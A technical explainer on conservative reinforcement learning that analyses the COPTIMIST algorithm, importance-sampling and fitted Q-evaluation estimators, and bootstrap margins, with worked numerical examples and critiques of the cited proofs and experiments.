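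(8 × 0.25 × 10 + 2 × 4 × 15) / 10 = 14

This is exactly right because the log has the expected proportions. With one order of four among the ten, the estimate would be 8.25, and with three it would be 19.75. The method is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average, but the result depends heavily on a few observations with large weights. If the old policy never ordered four, there would be nothing to reweight. For the same reason, importance sampling can't evaluate the fill-to-six policy from the baseline's records.

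For a whole trajectory, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / π_old(a_H|s_H)]

The probabilities of customer demand are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no model. But the product of the ratios can become very large or very small. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a product of about 9,100, and a ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.00001.

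Most trajectories mix high and low ratios, so the average effect is smaller, but it still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The mean squared weight, which is 1 when the policies are identical, then grows by a factor of 1.04 at each step, reaching 7.1 after 50 steps and about 129,000 after 300. As a rule of thumb, the agent needs that many times as much data as it would if it ran the new policy itself. Matching the information from 100 episodes of the new policy therefore takes about 710 episodes of the old one if each lasts 50 steps, or 13 million if each lasts 300.

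One refinement weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. This helps, but *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that the variance can still diverge. The paper proposes a damped version whose variance stays bounded with suitable settings.

### Combining trajectories from many policies

A learning agent has data from many policies, some more like the candidate than others. The *balance heuristic*, which dates from 1995 work on computer graphics, compares each trajectory with the whole mixture of policies that have run. If the agent compared each trajectory only with the policy that produced it, a single old policy that rarely did what the candidate does would create very large weights.

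If the ordering example had a second old policy that orders four with probability 0.9, and both old policies ran equally often, the mixture would order four with probability 0.55. The weight of an order of four would then fall from 4 to 0.8/0.55 = 1.45. The weights also have an upper limit if the candidate itself produced some of the data. For example, if it ran in 5 of 100 episodes, no weight can exceed 20. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the balance heuristic as the most studied way to combine such data and notes that its variance is provably close to the lowest possible for this class of estimators.

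Papini and colleagues add a cap on the weights in their 2019 paper on OPTIMIST. With n past trajectories τ₁ to τ_n, which policies π₁ to π_n produced, the estimate for a policy π is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) · Σ min{C, w_i} · R(τ_i)

w_i = q(τ_i | π) / [(1/n) · Σ_j q(τ_i | π_j)]

Here R is the return, q(τ | π) is the probability of trajectory τ under π, and C is the cap. If returns can't be negative, the cap can only lower the estimate. In the example with one old policy, a cap of 2 reduces the estimate from 14 to 8. But the cap also prevents a single trajectory from dominating the result. The cap rises with the square root of n, so the error it causes disappears as data accumulate.

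The cap also makes it possible to prove a margin of error. In its simplest form, the margin is

β(π) = 2.75 · R_max · √(d₂ · ln(1/δ) / n)

where R_max is the largest possible return, δ is the permitted failure probability, 2.75 stands for √2 + 4/3, and d₂ is the mean squared weight under the mixture. The quantity d₂ measures how far the candidate is from the data. Suppose R_max is 100 and δ is 0.05. After 100 episodes, the margin is 48 even in the ideal case of d₂ = 1, and 127 if d₂ is 7.1. To get it down to 10 takes about 2,300 episodes in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

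### COPTIMIST

Daoudi and colleagues combine this estimator with the conservative test in COPTIMIST. In each episode k, the algorithm does the following.

1. It calculates Ĵ and β for the policies in a class fixed in advance.
2. It selects the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, Ĵ + β.
3. It checks whether the sum of Ĵ − β, over the past policies and the candidate, is at least (1 − α) · k · J(π_b).
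4. If so, it runs the candidate, and otherwise it runs the baseline. It stores the trajectory in either case.

The same β thus makes a policy attractive to explore and hard to approve. If the firm doesn't know the baseline's value, the agent estimates it from the same data and uses the upper end of the estimated range, which makes the test stricter. Azize and Gaizi had also proposed a variant that finds all the policies that pass the test and then picks the most promising. It runs the baseline less often because it can choose a moderately ambitious policy when the most ambitious one fails the test.

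A COPTIMIST policy can choose its actions at random at every step, which leads to the exponential growth described above. It can also draw its parameters at random once, at the start of the episode, and follow the resulting rule throughout. The weight is then a single ratio between the probabilities of those parameters, however long the episode is. Both COPTIMIST experiments use this second approach, so they avoid the problem of long episodes but provide no evidence on how well the estimator performs on long episodes when actions are random at every step.

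### The theorem and the idea of its proof

The theorem has a safety part and a learning part. With probability at least 1 − δ, the conservative condition holds after every one of K episodes, and regret is at most a constant c times

R_OPT(K) + [Δ_b / (α J(π_b))] · [2(v L_K)² / (Δ_b + α μ_b) + H + L D π² / 6]

This is the version for data with bounded variance. R_OPT(K) is the regret of OPTIMIST in the episodes when the candidate ran, and it grows with √K. The rest is the regret from the baseline episodes. Δ_b is the difference in value between the best policy and the baseline, v is an upper limit on d₂, and L_K grows with the logarithm of K. L measures how sharply the value can change with the policy's parameters, D is the size of the parameter range, and π in the last term is the number 3.14. The constraint matters less and less over a long run because the baseline term grows so slowly.

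The idea of the proof is that the agent needs the baseline only for a finite time. If the margins are valid, the candidate's optimistic estimate is at least the value of the best policy. Its pessimistic estimate is 2β lower, so it is at least J(π_b) + Δ_b − 2β. The candidate passes without drawing on the budget once this exceeds (1 − α) J(π_b), that is, once

2β ≤ Δ_b + α J(π_b)

Since β shrinks as data accumulate, this must eventually happen, and every later candidate adds to the budget. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the baseline has value 0.5, the best policy has value 0.6, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The agent then reaches this point after about 4,000 episodes if d₂ is 1 and about 8,000 if d₂ is 2. These figures ignore the extra margin needed for the guarantee to hold in all episodes at once.

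Several printed formulas contain slips. The regret bound uses μ_b without defining it. Azize and Gaizi define it as the baseline's value, and the proof writes J(π_b) in its place, so μ_b is J(π_b). The last step of the proof yields v L_K, but the theorem prints its square, so the printed bound is looser than necessary.

A sign error in the appendix would matter more to anyone who implements the method. The Rényi divergence, which measures the distance between policies, has the factor 1/(1 − α) where it should have 1/(α − 1). (Here α is the order of the divergence, not the slack.) With the printed sign, a mean squared weight of 7.1 becomes 0.14, and the margin shrinks as the candidate moves further from the data. The appendix also defines the mixture as a plain sum of the old policies' distributions, when it should multiply each distribution by the share of trajectories its policy produced.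 Azize and Gaizi give both formulas correctly.

### Do the three assumptions hold?

Daoudi and colleagues assume that the baseline isn't already optimal. A firm can't check this, but the assumption hardly matters, because an agent loses nothing by returning to an optimal baseline. The proof divides by Δ_b + α J(π_b), which stays positive when Δ_b is zero as long as J(π_b) is positive. The theorem needs this condition on J(π_b), but the paper doesn't list it as an assumption.

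They also assume that the parameters lie in a limited range and that small changes to them cause only small changes in value. A finite class of policies doesn't need this assumption. An ordering rule with whole-number thresholds violates it, since its value jumps when a threshold moves from three to four. Drawing the threshold from a bell curve smooths out the jump, but the agent then never stops trying the neighbours of the best threshold.

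The most demanding assumption by far is that d₂ stays below some limit v for every candidate and every possible history of policies. One possible history is that only the baseline has ever run, so the assumption implies that the baseline's records alone would eventually be enough to evaluate every policy in the class. A firm in that position could find the best policy without exploration. The warehouse's baseline doesn't meet this condition.

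Policies that draw their parameters from normal distributions with fixed variances do satisfy the assumption, because any two such distributions overlap. The limit can still be very large. In the hill-climbing experiment described below, the means of the two parameters can differ by up to 2 and 20, with variances of 0.15 and 3. The mean squared weight between policies at opposite corners of this range is e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹. The theorem holds for any finite v, but with one this large it gives no useful guarantee within a realistic number of episodes.

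### Policies chosen from the same data

The margin β has a further problem, which the three assumptions don't address. The result behind it requires a candidate chosen without looking at the data, and independent trajectories from each old policy. COPTIMIST picks a candidate that looks good on the data, and it picked the old policies in the same way.

A small example shows how much this can matter. An agent goes left or right with equal probability. Either way, the return is equally likely to be 0 or 100, so every policy is worth 50. After one episode, the agent adopts a policy that always repeats its action if the return was 100 and always takes the other action if it was 0. It then evaluates this new policy on the same episode. If the return was 100, the weight is 2 and the estimate is 200; if it was 0, the weight and the estimate are both 0. The average estimate is 100, twice the true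 value.

*Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti et al., 2025) analyses this kind of bias. It shows that an estimator which combines data from several policies may be biased as soon as the second policy depends on the first trajectory. Papini and Metelli worked on both this paper and OPTIMIST.

If the class of policies is finite, the agent can widen the margin until it holds for all of them at once, and so for whichever one it picks. Daoudi and colleagues do this by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of policies. For a continuous class, their proof accounts for the agent's choice only near the best policy and treats the candidate itself as if the agent had fixed it in advance.

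Even in the finite case, the weights depend on the data in another way, because the mixture in the denominator includes policies that the agent chose after seeing the trajectory it is now reweighting. Montenegro and colleagues deal with both kinds of dependence by changing how the weights are limited and using a bound for sequences in which each step depends on the previous ones. Their result is for policy gradient estimates, so it doesn't directly repair COPTIMIST's test, though it suggests that a repair is possible. As printed, the proof doesn't establish that COPTIMIST is safe.

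### Two small experiments

Daoudi and colleagues compared COPTIMIST with CUCBVI on a three-by-four grid. An episode lasts ten steps, and the agent earns 0.5 at the goal and −1 in the trap. With α = 0.1, neither algorithm violated the conservative condition, and CUCBVI had lower regret. Daoudi and colleagues expected the lower regret because model-based algorithms usually do better on small problems.

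The result is weaker for COPTIMIST than it sounds, because the experiment made its task very easy. Its policies follow a known optimal policy with some probability and otherwise act at random. COPTIMIST had to learn only one parameter, which controls how often to follow the optimal policy, while CUCBVI had to learn the whole task. The regret also compares COPTIMIST only with the best policy in its own class. The experiment does show that the estimator shares information between policies, because the confidence intervals narrowed both for policies that had run often and for similar ones. Learning was faster when the random draws of the parameter were more spread out, because each episode then gave more information about the other policies.

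The other experiment was Continuous MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Its states and actions are continuous, so CUCBVI can't handle it without first discretizing them. The horizon was 300 steps, and the baseline, taken from a half-finished OPTIMIST run, had an average return of 17. With α = 0.5, the agent had to average at least 8.5 per episode. COPTIMIST performed almost as well as OPTIMIST and never violated this condition. OPTIMIST improved faster but violated it for some of the time. The curves are averages of only five runs.

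To get this result, Daoudi and colleagues capped β at 20, whatever the formula gave, which gives up the formal guarantee. With the cap of 100 they tried first, the agent needed more than 5,000 episodes to converge. It found good policies but rarely ran them, and after 5,000 episodes the formula still gave margins of about 100.

The size of the limit explains the difference. With a margin of 20, a candidate needs an estimate of at least 28.5 to pass without using any budget. With a margin of 100, it needs at least 108.5. No policy can reach 108.5 in the standard version of the task, because the car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top and loses some for the force it uses. At the margin of 100, a candidate with an estimate of 90 uses 18.5 of the budget each time it runs, while a baseline episode adds only 8.5.

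The limit also changes how the agent explores. Once all the margins exceed 20, every policy gets the same bonus, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate. The lack of violations suggests the theoretical margins are wider than this task requires. But Daoudi and colleagues chose the limit of 20 on the task itself, and a firm with a live system would have to choose a limit before seeing the results.

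### Why COPTIMIST does not scale

Daoudi and colleagues give three reasons why COPTIMIST can't handle large problems. The first is that finding the policy with the highest optimistic estimate is a hard search. The version in the MountainCar experiment checks every point on a grid that becomes finer over time. With their setting, the grid has ten values per parameter after 1,000 episodes, which makes 100 policies for two parameters and ten billion for ten. Using a grid also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the extra regret from the baseline episodes can then grow as K^(2/3) instead of logarithmically.

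To calculate β, the agent also needs an upper bound on the divergence between the candidate and the mixture of all earlier policies. Such bounds exist for mixtures of Gaussians, but the calculation may be intractable for other kinds of policies.

Finally, importance sampling works only if the policies produce similar trajectories. Otherwise, the agent has to try almost every policy separately. If the parameters are drawn once per episode, the length of the episode no longer matters, but the mean squared weight grows exponentially with the number of parameters instead. Suppose the candidate's average differs from the old policy's by a fifth of a standard deviation in every parameter. The mean squared weight is then 1.08 with two parameters and about 10¹⁷ with a thousand, which is few for a neural network.

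## The off-policy evaluator

In the deep version of their design, Daoudi and colleagues replace importance sampling with a regression method called fitted Q-evaluation. It avoids the long products of weights, but it can be badly wrong about actions missing from the data.

### What the test needs

The conservative test compares a sum of values with a requirement, so the evaluator has to estimate a policy's value in the same units as the baseline's. It has to do this before every episode, for a candidate policy that has never run, using data that many earlier policies collected.

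Picking the best of several policies is easier, because an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order. Suppose three ordering policies are worth 60, 84 and 114 a year, and the evaluator overestimates each by 30. The estimates are 90, 114 and 144, so a firm that picks the highest still gets the best policy. But in the first year, when the test requires 86.4, all three policies pass, although only the third is worth that much.

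If the evaluator also overestimates the baseline by 30, most of the error cancels. The requirement rises to 0.9 × 126 = 113.4, and the policy worth 60 fails. The policy worth 84 still passes, by 0.6. But a firm can't count on this, because the evaluator has plenty of data about the baseline and little about a new candidate, so the two errors will usually differ.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats estimating a policy's value and selecting a policy as separate objectives. Some methods serve only selection, such as the measure in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) for choosing between trained models without running them. The standard benchmark, *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021), scores evaluators on both objectives. It measures the average error of the estimates, how well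 they rank the policies, and how much a firm would lose by picking the policy with the highest estimate. The conservative design depends mainly on the average error, but this measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, even though overestimating a candidate can cause a violation and underestimating it only causes an unnecessary fallback.

### Backward regression

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q-evaluation to check whether policies learned from logged data respect given limits. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Since this depends on what happens later, the method starts with the last step and works backwards. For episodes of fixed length, it solves one regression per step:

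Q̂_h = the function g that minimizes (1/N) · Σ_i [g(s_h^i, a_h^i) − y_h^i]²

y_h^i = r_h^i + Σ_a′ π(a′ | s_{h+1}^i) · Q̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a′)

Here i indexes the N logged trajectories, and g can be any function of a chosen type, such as a neural network of a given size. The regression target y is the logged reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which is zero after the last step. To estimate J(π), the evaluator averages Q̂₁ over the actions that the target policy might take in the starting state. The rewards and next states come from the log and the next action comes from the target policy, so the method doesn't need the probabilities with which the old policies chose their actions.

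In a two-step example, the log contains action a twice at step 2, with rewards of 4 and 6, and action b once, with a reward of 1. The regression gives 5 for a and 1 for b. The target policy chooses each action half the time, so the state is worth 3. A first action with a reward of 2 that leads to this state is then worth 2 + 3 = 5. The plain average of the three logged returns would be higher, at 5.67, because the old policy chose a more often.

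For tasks without a fixed end, Le and colleagues use a single function for all steps and discount later rewards. They repeat the regression many times, using the previous round's estimates to compute the new targets.

Fitted Q-iteration is an older algorithm that differs only in assuming the best next action instead of the target policy's. In the example it gives 2 + 5 = 7, the value of the best policy. Fitted Q-iteration appears in the bootstrap pseudocode in Daoudi and colleagues' appendix, presumably by mistake. An agent that followed the pseudocode literally would give every candidate the value of the best policy, and the test would approve almost any candidate.

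A few extreme rewards can also distort the regression, because it minimizes squared errors. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compares it with a method that estimates the quantiles of the return, on 400 simulated datasets whose rewards have infinite variance. All of the quantile method's estimates lay between −0.2 and 0.2, but a notable share of the squared-error estimates did not. The warehouse doesn't have such extreme rewards, but an insurer or an advertiser might.

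### A missing record

If the log doesn't contain the record of b, the regression still gives 5 for a, but no data determine the value of b. Call it x. The first action is then worth

2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × x = 4.5 + x/2

A table that starts at zero and never updates the entry for b gives x = 0 and a total of 4.5. A regression that treats the two actions as similar gives x = 5 and a total of 7. A neural network might produce x = 20 and a total of 14.5. All three fit the remaining records equally well, so a good fit does not show that the estimate is accurate. The estimate now depends on *extrapolation*, the regression's prediction for a case it has no data on. If the firm knows that rewards lie between 0 and 10, it can conclude only that the true answer is between 4.5 and 9.5.

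Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the usual coverage condition that the old policy must have some chance of visiting every state and action that the target policy visits. They add that a finite dataset can lack relevant records even then. For example, if the old policy chooses action b one time in ten, ten visits to the state leave no record of b about 35 per cent of the time. More data would solve this problem but would not help with the warehouse's baseline, which never has five items in stock.

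A log can mislead even when it contains the action. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) points out that people may act on information that the log doesn't record. If a manager ordered six items whenever a festival was coming, the regression would attribute sales caused by the festival to the larger order. Data that the agent collects with its own policies don't have this problem, but a firm's older records may.

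In their robot experiments, Daoudi and colleagues found that even their pessimistic estimates were too high. They corrected for this by replacing α in the test with α_r · α, where α_r is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and α_r = 0.5, for example, the agent has to show 90 per cent of the baseline's performance instead of 80.

They attribute the overestimates to function approximation and cite work on Q-learning, which overestimates because it takes the maximum of several uncertain values. Fitted Q-evaluation takes no maximum, but the learning agent does. It proposes actions with high estimated values, some of which are overestimates, and an evaluator that trains a similar network on the same data is likely to make the same errors. A fixed correction can offset small errors, but it would not have been enough when an action worth 5 was estimated at 14.5.

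### How large the error can get

Le and colleagues prove a bound on the error of fitted Q-evaluation. Leaving out a term that disappears as the number of regression rounds grows, it is

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √γ / (1 − γ)^1.5 · √β · (2d + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, d is the largest error that can remain when the chosen type of function is fitted to the regression targets, and ε shrinks as data accumulate. The coefficient β measures how much more often some sequence of policies could visit a state-action pair than it appears in the data. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 995. If β is 4, d is zero and ε is 0.01, the bound is about 20. For rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value lies between 0 and 100, so the bound is a fifth of that range.

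For a problem with finitely many states and actions, β is finite only if the data have some chance of containing everything a policy could reach. Le and colleagues leave out this condition. The warehouse has only seven stock levels, but β is infinite for its baseline's records, so the bound is vacuous.

A finite β can be enormous too. In a "combination lock", one action in each state leads forward and the other leads back to the start. If the lock has 20 steps and the old policy acts at random, about one episode in a million reaches the end. An evaluator then needs roughly a million episodes to estimate what a policy that always moves forward would earn.

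Linear regression can fail even when its assumptions about the true values are correct. Suppose the log contains only orders of three items, the target policy always orders six, and the expected profit is zero whatever the manager does. The evaluator assumes that an order's value is proportional to its size, which is correct here because the slope is zero. By chance, the logged profits in the last month average 0.03, so the evaluator estimates 0.01 per item, or 0.06 for an order of six. In the month before, it assigns this 0.06 to the logged order of three, which makes 0.02 per item and 0.12 for six. The error doubles with each earlier month, and 20 months before the last one it exceeds 10,000 per item. Capping the estimate at the largest possible return would not make it useful.

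Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 that no other evaluator can avoid this difficulty in general. Even when the true values of every policy are linear in known features and the data cover all of these features well, the number of records that any method needs for a useful estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

The usual solution is to assume more about the regression. For their guarantee on the complete learning method, Le and colleagues assume that the chosen type of function can represent every regression target exactly, not just the true values. The evaluator in the example violates this assumption. If next month's order is worth 0.06, every order this month gains 0.06, whatever its size, and a line through zero can't represent that. Daoudi and colleagues point to work from 2020 that derives confidence bounds for fitted Q-evaluation with linear functions. But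 the assumption is hard to verify for a neural network. A larger network is more likely to satisfy it but needs more data.

The error also grows more slowly if the candidate resembles the old policies. If the log had contained orders of five, each step back would have multiplied the error by 1.2 instead of 2, and an error of 0.01 would have grown to 0.38 after 20 steps. A learning agent that changes its policy gradually therefore makes evaluation much easier.

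A more technical response is to reweight the data. Discounting makes errors shrink from one regression round to the next, but only on average over the states and actions that the target policy visits. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) therefore reweight the log to match those visits, which lets them drop an assumption they otherwise need. The evaluator then has to estimate the weights, and reweighting can't make up for visits missing from the log.

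### Weights for states, corrections and learned models

Methods of the DICE family estimate such weights and use them directly to average the logged rewards. The weight of a state and action is how often the target policy would visit that pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the log. In the two-step example, action a makes up two thirds of the records at step 2 and should make up half, so its weight is 0.75, while action b's weight is 1.5. The weighted average reward is (0.75 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 + 1.5 × 1)/3 = 3, the same as with fitted Q-evaluation.

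These weights don't multiply along the trajectory. In the earlier example with ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, the weights stay at 1.2 and 0.8 however long the episode is, provided that the choice of action doesn't affect later states. The methods find the weights by requiring that the target policy be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from another state. DualDICE and related methods search for weights that satisfy this balance condition across a class of test functions. Van der Laan and colleagues describe this optimization as potentially demanding and numerically delicate. DICE methods would suit a conservative agent with long episodes and data from many policies, since they can treat all the data as one pool. Daoudi and colleagues name this family as a direction for future work.

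A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a regression estimate and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Suppose the regression gives b a value of 3 instead of 1, so that the state's estimated value is 4. The errors on the three records are −1, 1 and −2, and their weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. The average correction is therefore −1, and the result is 3 again. Without the record of b, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 4.

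For a whole episode, the weight at each step is the product of all the ratios so far, so long episodes cause the same problem as in plain importance sampling. The method suits short episodes in which the agent logs the probability of each action. A conservative agent can easily log these probabilities, since it runs all the policies itself. Voloshin and colleagues found that doubly robust methods often did worse than plain regression when outcomes were random or the policies differed a lot, especially with little data.

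The evaluator can also learn a model of the system, as CUCBVI does, and then simulate the candidate in it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that such models generally have low variance but uncontrolled bias, because they learn from situations that may not matter to the target policy. Small errors can also build up over a long simulation.

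In the conservative design, a learned model has the practical advantage that it can evaluate any number of policies, while fitted Q-evaluation needs a new set of regressions for each one. The algorithm evaluates all past policies again before every episode. If every episode brought a new policy, 1,000 episodes would require about 500,000 evaluations, and an ensemble of five would multiply this by five. The agent could keep its old estimates, but it would then not benefit from new data about those policies. A learned model is most attractive where the firm already knows how the system works, as in the warehouse, where only the demand is uncertain.

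### Why fitted Q-evaluation

Daoudi and colleagues chose fitted Q-evaluation because it reduces the problem to regression, which neural networks handle well, and because it is widely used in continuous control. They had few alternatives for their second learning agent, which controls simulated robots with continuous actions. According to Voloshin and colleagues, importance sampling and doubly robust methods did not work with such actions in 2019, and fitted Q-evaluation was perhaps the only regression method that could be adapted to them.

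The original experiments also favoured it. Le and colleagues compared it with importance sampling and two doubly robust methods, using between 10 and 100 per cent of the data and running 30 trials for each amount. On a small grid, it was about as accurate as the doubly robust methods. It was clearly the most accurate in a car-racing game with 96-by-96-pixel images as states and about 94,000 logged steps. But the method's inventors ran these tests, and they evaluated only one selected policy in each task.

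### Settings that nobody can check

The user of an evaluator has to choose settings such as the size of the network and the number of regression rounds. The user can't do this as in ordinary regression, by keeping the version that best predicts data held back from training, because the log contains no true values to compare the evaluator's estimates with.

One could check instead whether the estimate for each step equals the reward plus the estimate for the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10, so the action is worth 5. With correct estimates, the two sides differ by 5 on every record of this step, which gives a squared error of 25. If the evaluator wrongly values the two states at 2.5 and 7.5, the squared error is 6.25 at this step and 6.25 at the next, or 12.5 in total, so the wrong estimates score better on this check.

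van der Laan and colleagues avoid squaring the errors. They multiply each one by the difference between the estimates of two competing evaluators and then take the average. Errors due to luck cancel out, while systematic ones remain. In their experiments, which included the simulated robot Hopper, this was competitive with the best earlier method of the same kind and often more accurate on Hopper. That researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026 suggests that a firm should not expect to tune an evaluator reliably from its logs alone. A conservative agent does get some feedback, because it can compare the estimate for each approved candidate with the return that follows, but by then the candidate has already run.

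### How accurate evaluators are

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments, with ten repetitions of each experiment, and measured the true value of each target policy by running it 10,000 times. No method was consistently best. Fitted Q-evaluation came within 10 per cent of the most accurate method in 23.7 per cent of cases. MAGIC, which combines fitted Q-evaluation with importance weights, did so in 30.0 per cent of cases, and the best form of importance sampling did so in 4.7 per cent. Learned models were among the worst regression methods, particularly when the state was an image.

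These percentages show only which methods did better than others. In the Atari game Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no regression method clearly beat using the old policy's average return as the estimate, which requires no evaluation of the new policy. In another comparison, making episodes longer increased the error tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies increased it a hundredfold.

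Fu and colleagues' benchmark moved the comparison to simulated robots and made it deliberately hard. As *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the logs come from various sources and the target policies from online learning, so the target policies are less likely to visit the states in the logs. Results also depend on how random the target policies are. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) added noise to their actions, and both importance sampling and doubly robust estimates were more accurate than in the earlier benchmark.

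Learned models have improved since 2019. According to *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), the best model-based evaluator was a model that predicts the next state one component at a time. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reported that energy-based transition models led the benchmark of Fu and colleagues by a significant margin. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to generate trajectories that the target policy might follow. The 2019 results are therefore no longer a good reason to prefer fitted Q-evaluation to a learned model on robot tasks.

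The comparison by Yu and colleagues, published in October 2026, uses 6,700 dataset-policy pairs from four areas. The datasets are small, and every problem has few enough states and actions to fit in a table. The figures are average absolute errors in the units of each task's return, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Evaluator | Grid navigation (4–32 trajectories) | Tumour treatment (8–48) | Vehicle dispatch (4–24) | Intensive care (24–160) |
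|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Learned model | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| InCOPE, trained for the area | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

Fitted Q-evaluation was less accurate than the learned model in all four areas and less accurate than importance sampling in three. In vehicle dispatch, its error was more than 20 times that of importance sampling. The learned model may have done better partly because it pools data from all time steps, while fitted Q-evaluation for fixed-length episodes can fit each step separately, which leaves fewer records for each regression. Where the system behaves the same way at every step, as the warehouse does, a firm should pool the data. These results are weak evidence about neural networks on large problems, but they show that fitted Q-evaluation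 isn't a safe default when data are scarce, as they are when a conservative agent starts out.

Yu and colleagues propose InCOPE, a neural network that learns to evaluate policies from thousands of simulated problems with known answers. For a new problem, it needs only the logged data and the target policy, with no further training. It could therefore evaluate many policies quickly, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulated problems match the real one. When the training problems had random rewards instead of realistic ones, the error for tumour treatment rose from 0.66 to 3.83. In grid navigation, a version that received no logged data had an error of 0.812, compared with 0.785 for the full version, so most of the accuracy there came from what the network had learned about such grids in training. A conservative agent that used InCOPE to approve a candidate policy on an unusual system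 would likewise be relying on what the network had learned from typical ones.

Since no evaluator is reliably the best, some researchers use several. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports estimates from a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust method for each treatment policy. A conservative agent could compute the same four estimates and use the lowest in its test. This would catch errors that only some of the methods make, but if the log has no record of action b, all four methods lack the same information.

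## Measuring how far the evaluator can be wrong

Fitted Q-evaluation gives a single estimate of a candidate policy's value, but the conservative test also requires a margin for how far the true value could fall below that estimate. COPTIMIST takes this margin from a theorem about importance sampling. Most other evaluators have no such theorem, so Daoudi and colleagues estimate the margin from the spread of estimates produced by a bootstrap or an ensemble.

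A pessimistic estimate is *calibrated* if it fails as often as intended. A 95 per cent lower bound, for example, should lie above the true value in about 5 per cent of cases. If it does so more often, the agent takes more risk than the bound implies. If it almost never does, the margin is probably wider than necessary, and the agent falls back to the baseline too often.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap works as follows.

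1. The evaluator estimates the candidate's value from all the stored data.
2. The agent draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the stored data, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
3. The evaluator repeats its regression on the new dataset, and the agent notes how far the result differs from the first estimate.
4. After many repetitions, the agent sorts the differences, takes a high quantile and subtracts it from the first estimate.

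Suppose the full data give an estimate of 100 and the agent draws 200 resamples. In 190 of them, the new estimate is at most 112. The 95 per cent quantile of the differences is then 12, and the pessimistic estimate is 88. Daoudi and colleagues take this quantile from a two-sided interval, so they would get the same result by setting δ to 0.1.

Subtracting the upper quantile gives a lower bound because a resample relates to the full data roughly as the full data relate to the world. If one resample in twenty raises the estimate by more than 12, there was a similar chance that the original data put the estimate more than 12 above the true value.

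This reasoning doesn't require the evaluator to be right on average, and fitted Q-evaluation usually isn't. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) give this as the bootstrap's advantage over the standard inequalities for bounding an average, which need unbiased estimates.

The bootstrap takes a lot of computation, though. Re-evaluating every past policy over 1,000 episodes takes about 500,000 evaluations, and 100 resamples for each would make it 50 million. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, propose a version that takes less. Given 100 episodes, for example, it could pick ten at random and then draw a dataset of 100 from those ten, with replacement. Each regression then has far fewer distinct records to process, and in their tests the intervals were about as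 good as the full bootstrap's.

Hao and colleagues also argue that the agent should resample whole episodes, because the steps within an episode depend on one another. In the extreme case, if all twelve months of a year had the same luck, ten years would contain ten independent observations, not 120, and resampling single months would make the margin too small by a factor of about 3.5. In their test on a small grid task, resampling episodes closely matched the true distribution of errors, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one. Daoudi and colleagues cite this work as a basis for their implementation, but the pseudocode in their appendix resamples single steps. An implementation of the design should resample episodes instead.

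### What "asymptotically valid" promises

The bootstrap is *asymptotically valid* under certain conditions, meaning that the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches the intended level as the amount of data grows without limit. There is no such guarantee for a finite sample, whether 20 episodes or 2,000. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), an earlier paper on the same use of the bootstrap, acknowledges this but adds that medical researchers consider the method safe enough for high-risk predictions.

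In the proof by Kostrikov and Nachum, the gap between the intended and the actual level shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as much data. They also point out that with a single record, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. The conservative loop starts in nearly the same situation. After one baseline episode, an agent that resamples whole episodes gets the same dataset every time, so its estimates differ only through randomness in training the network. The margin is therefore close to zero when the agent has the least data. A sensible implementation would run the baseline for a minimum number of episodes before evaluating any candidate.

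The proof also requires good coverage, meaning that every state and action the candidate would visit must appear in the data with a probability above some fixed minimum. Kostrikov and Nachum call this condition strong and say continuous problems almost never meet it. They also show that the usual argument for the bootstrap can fail without it.

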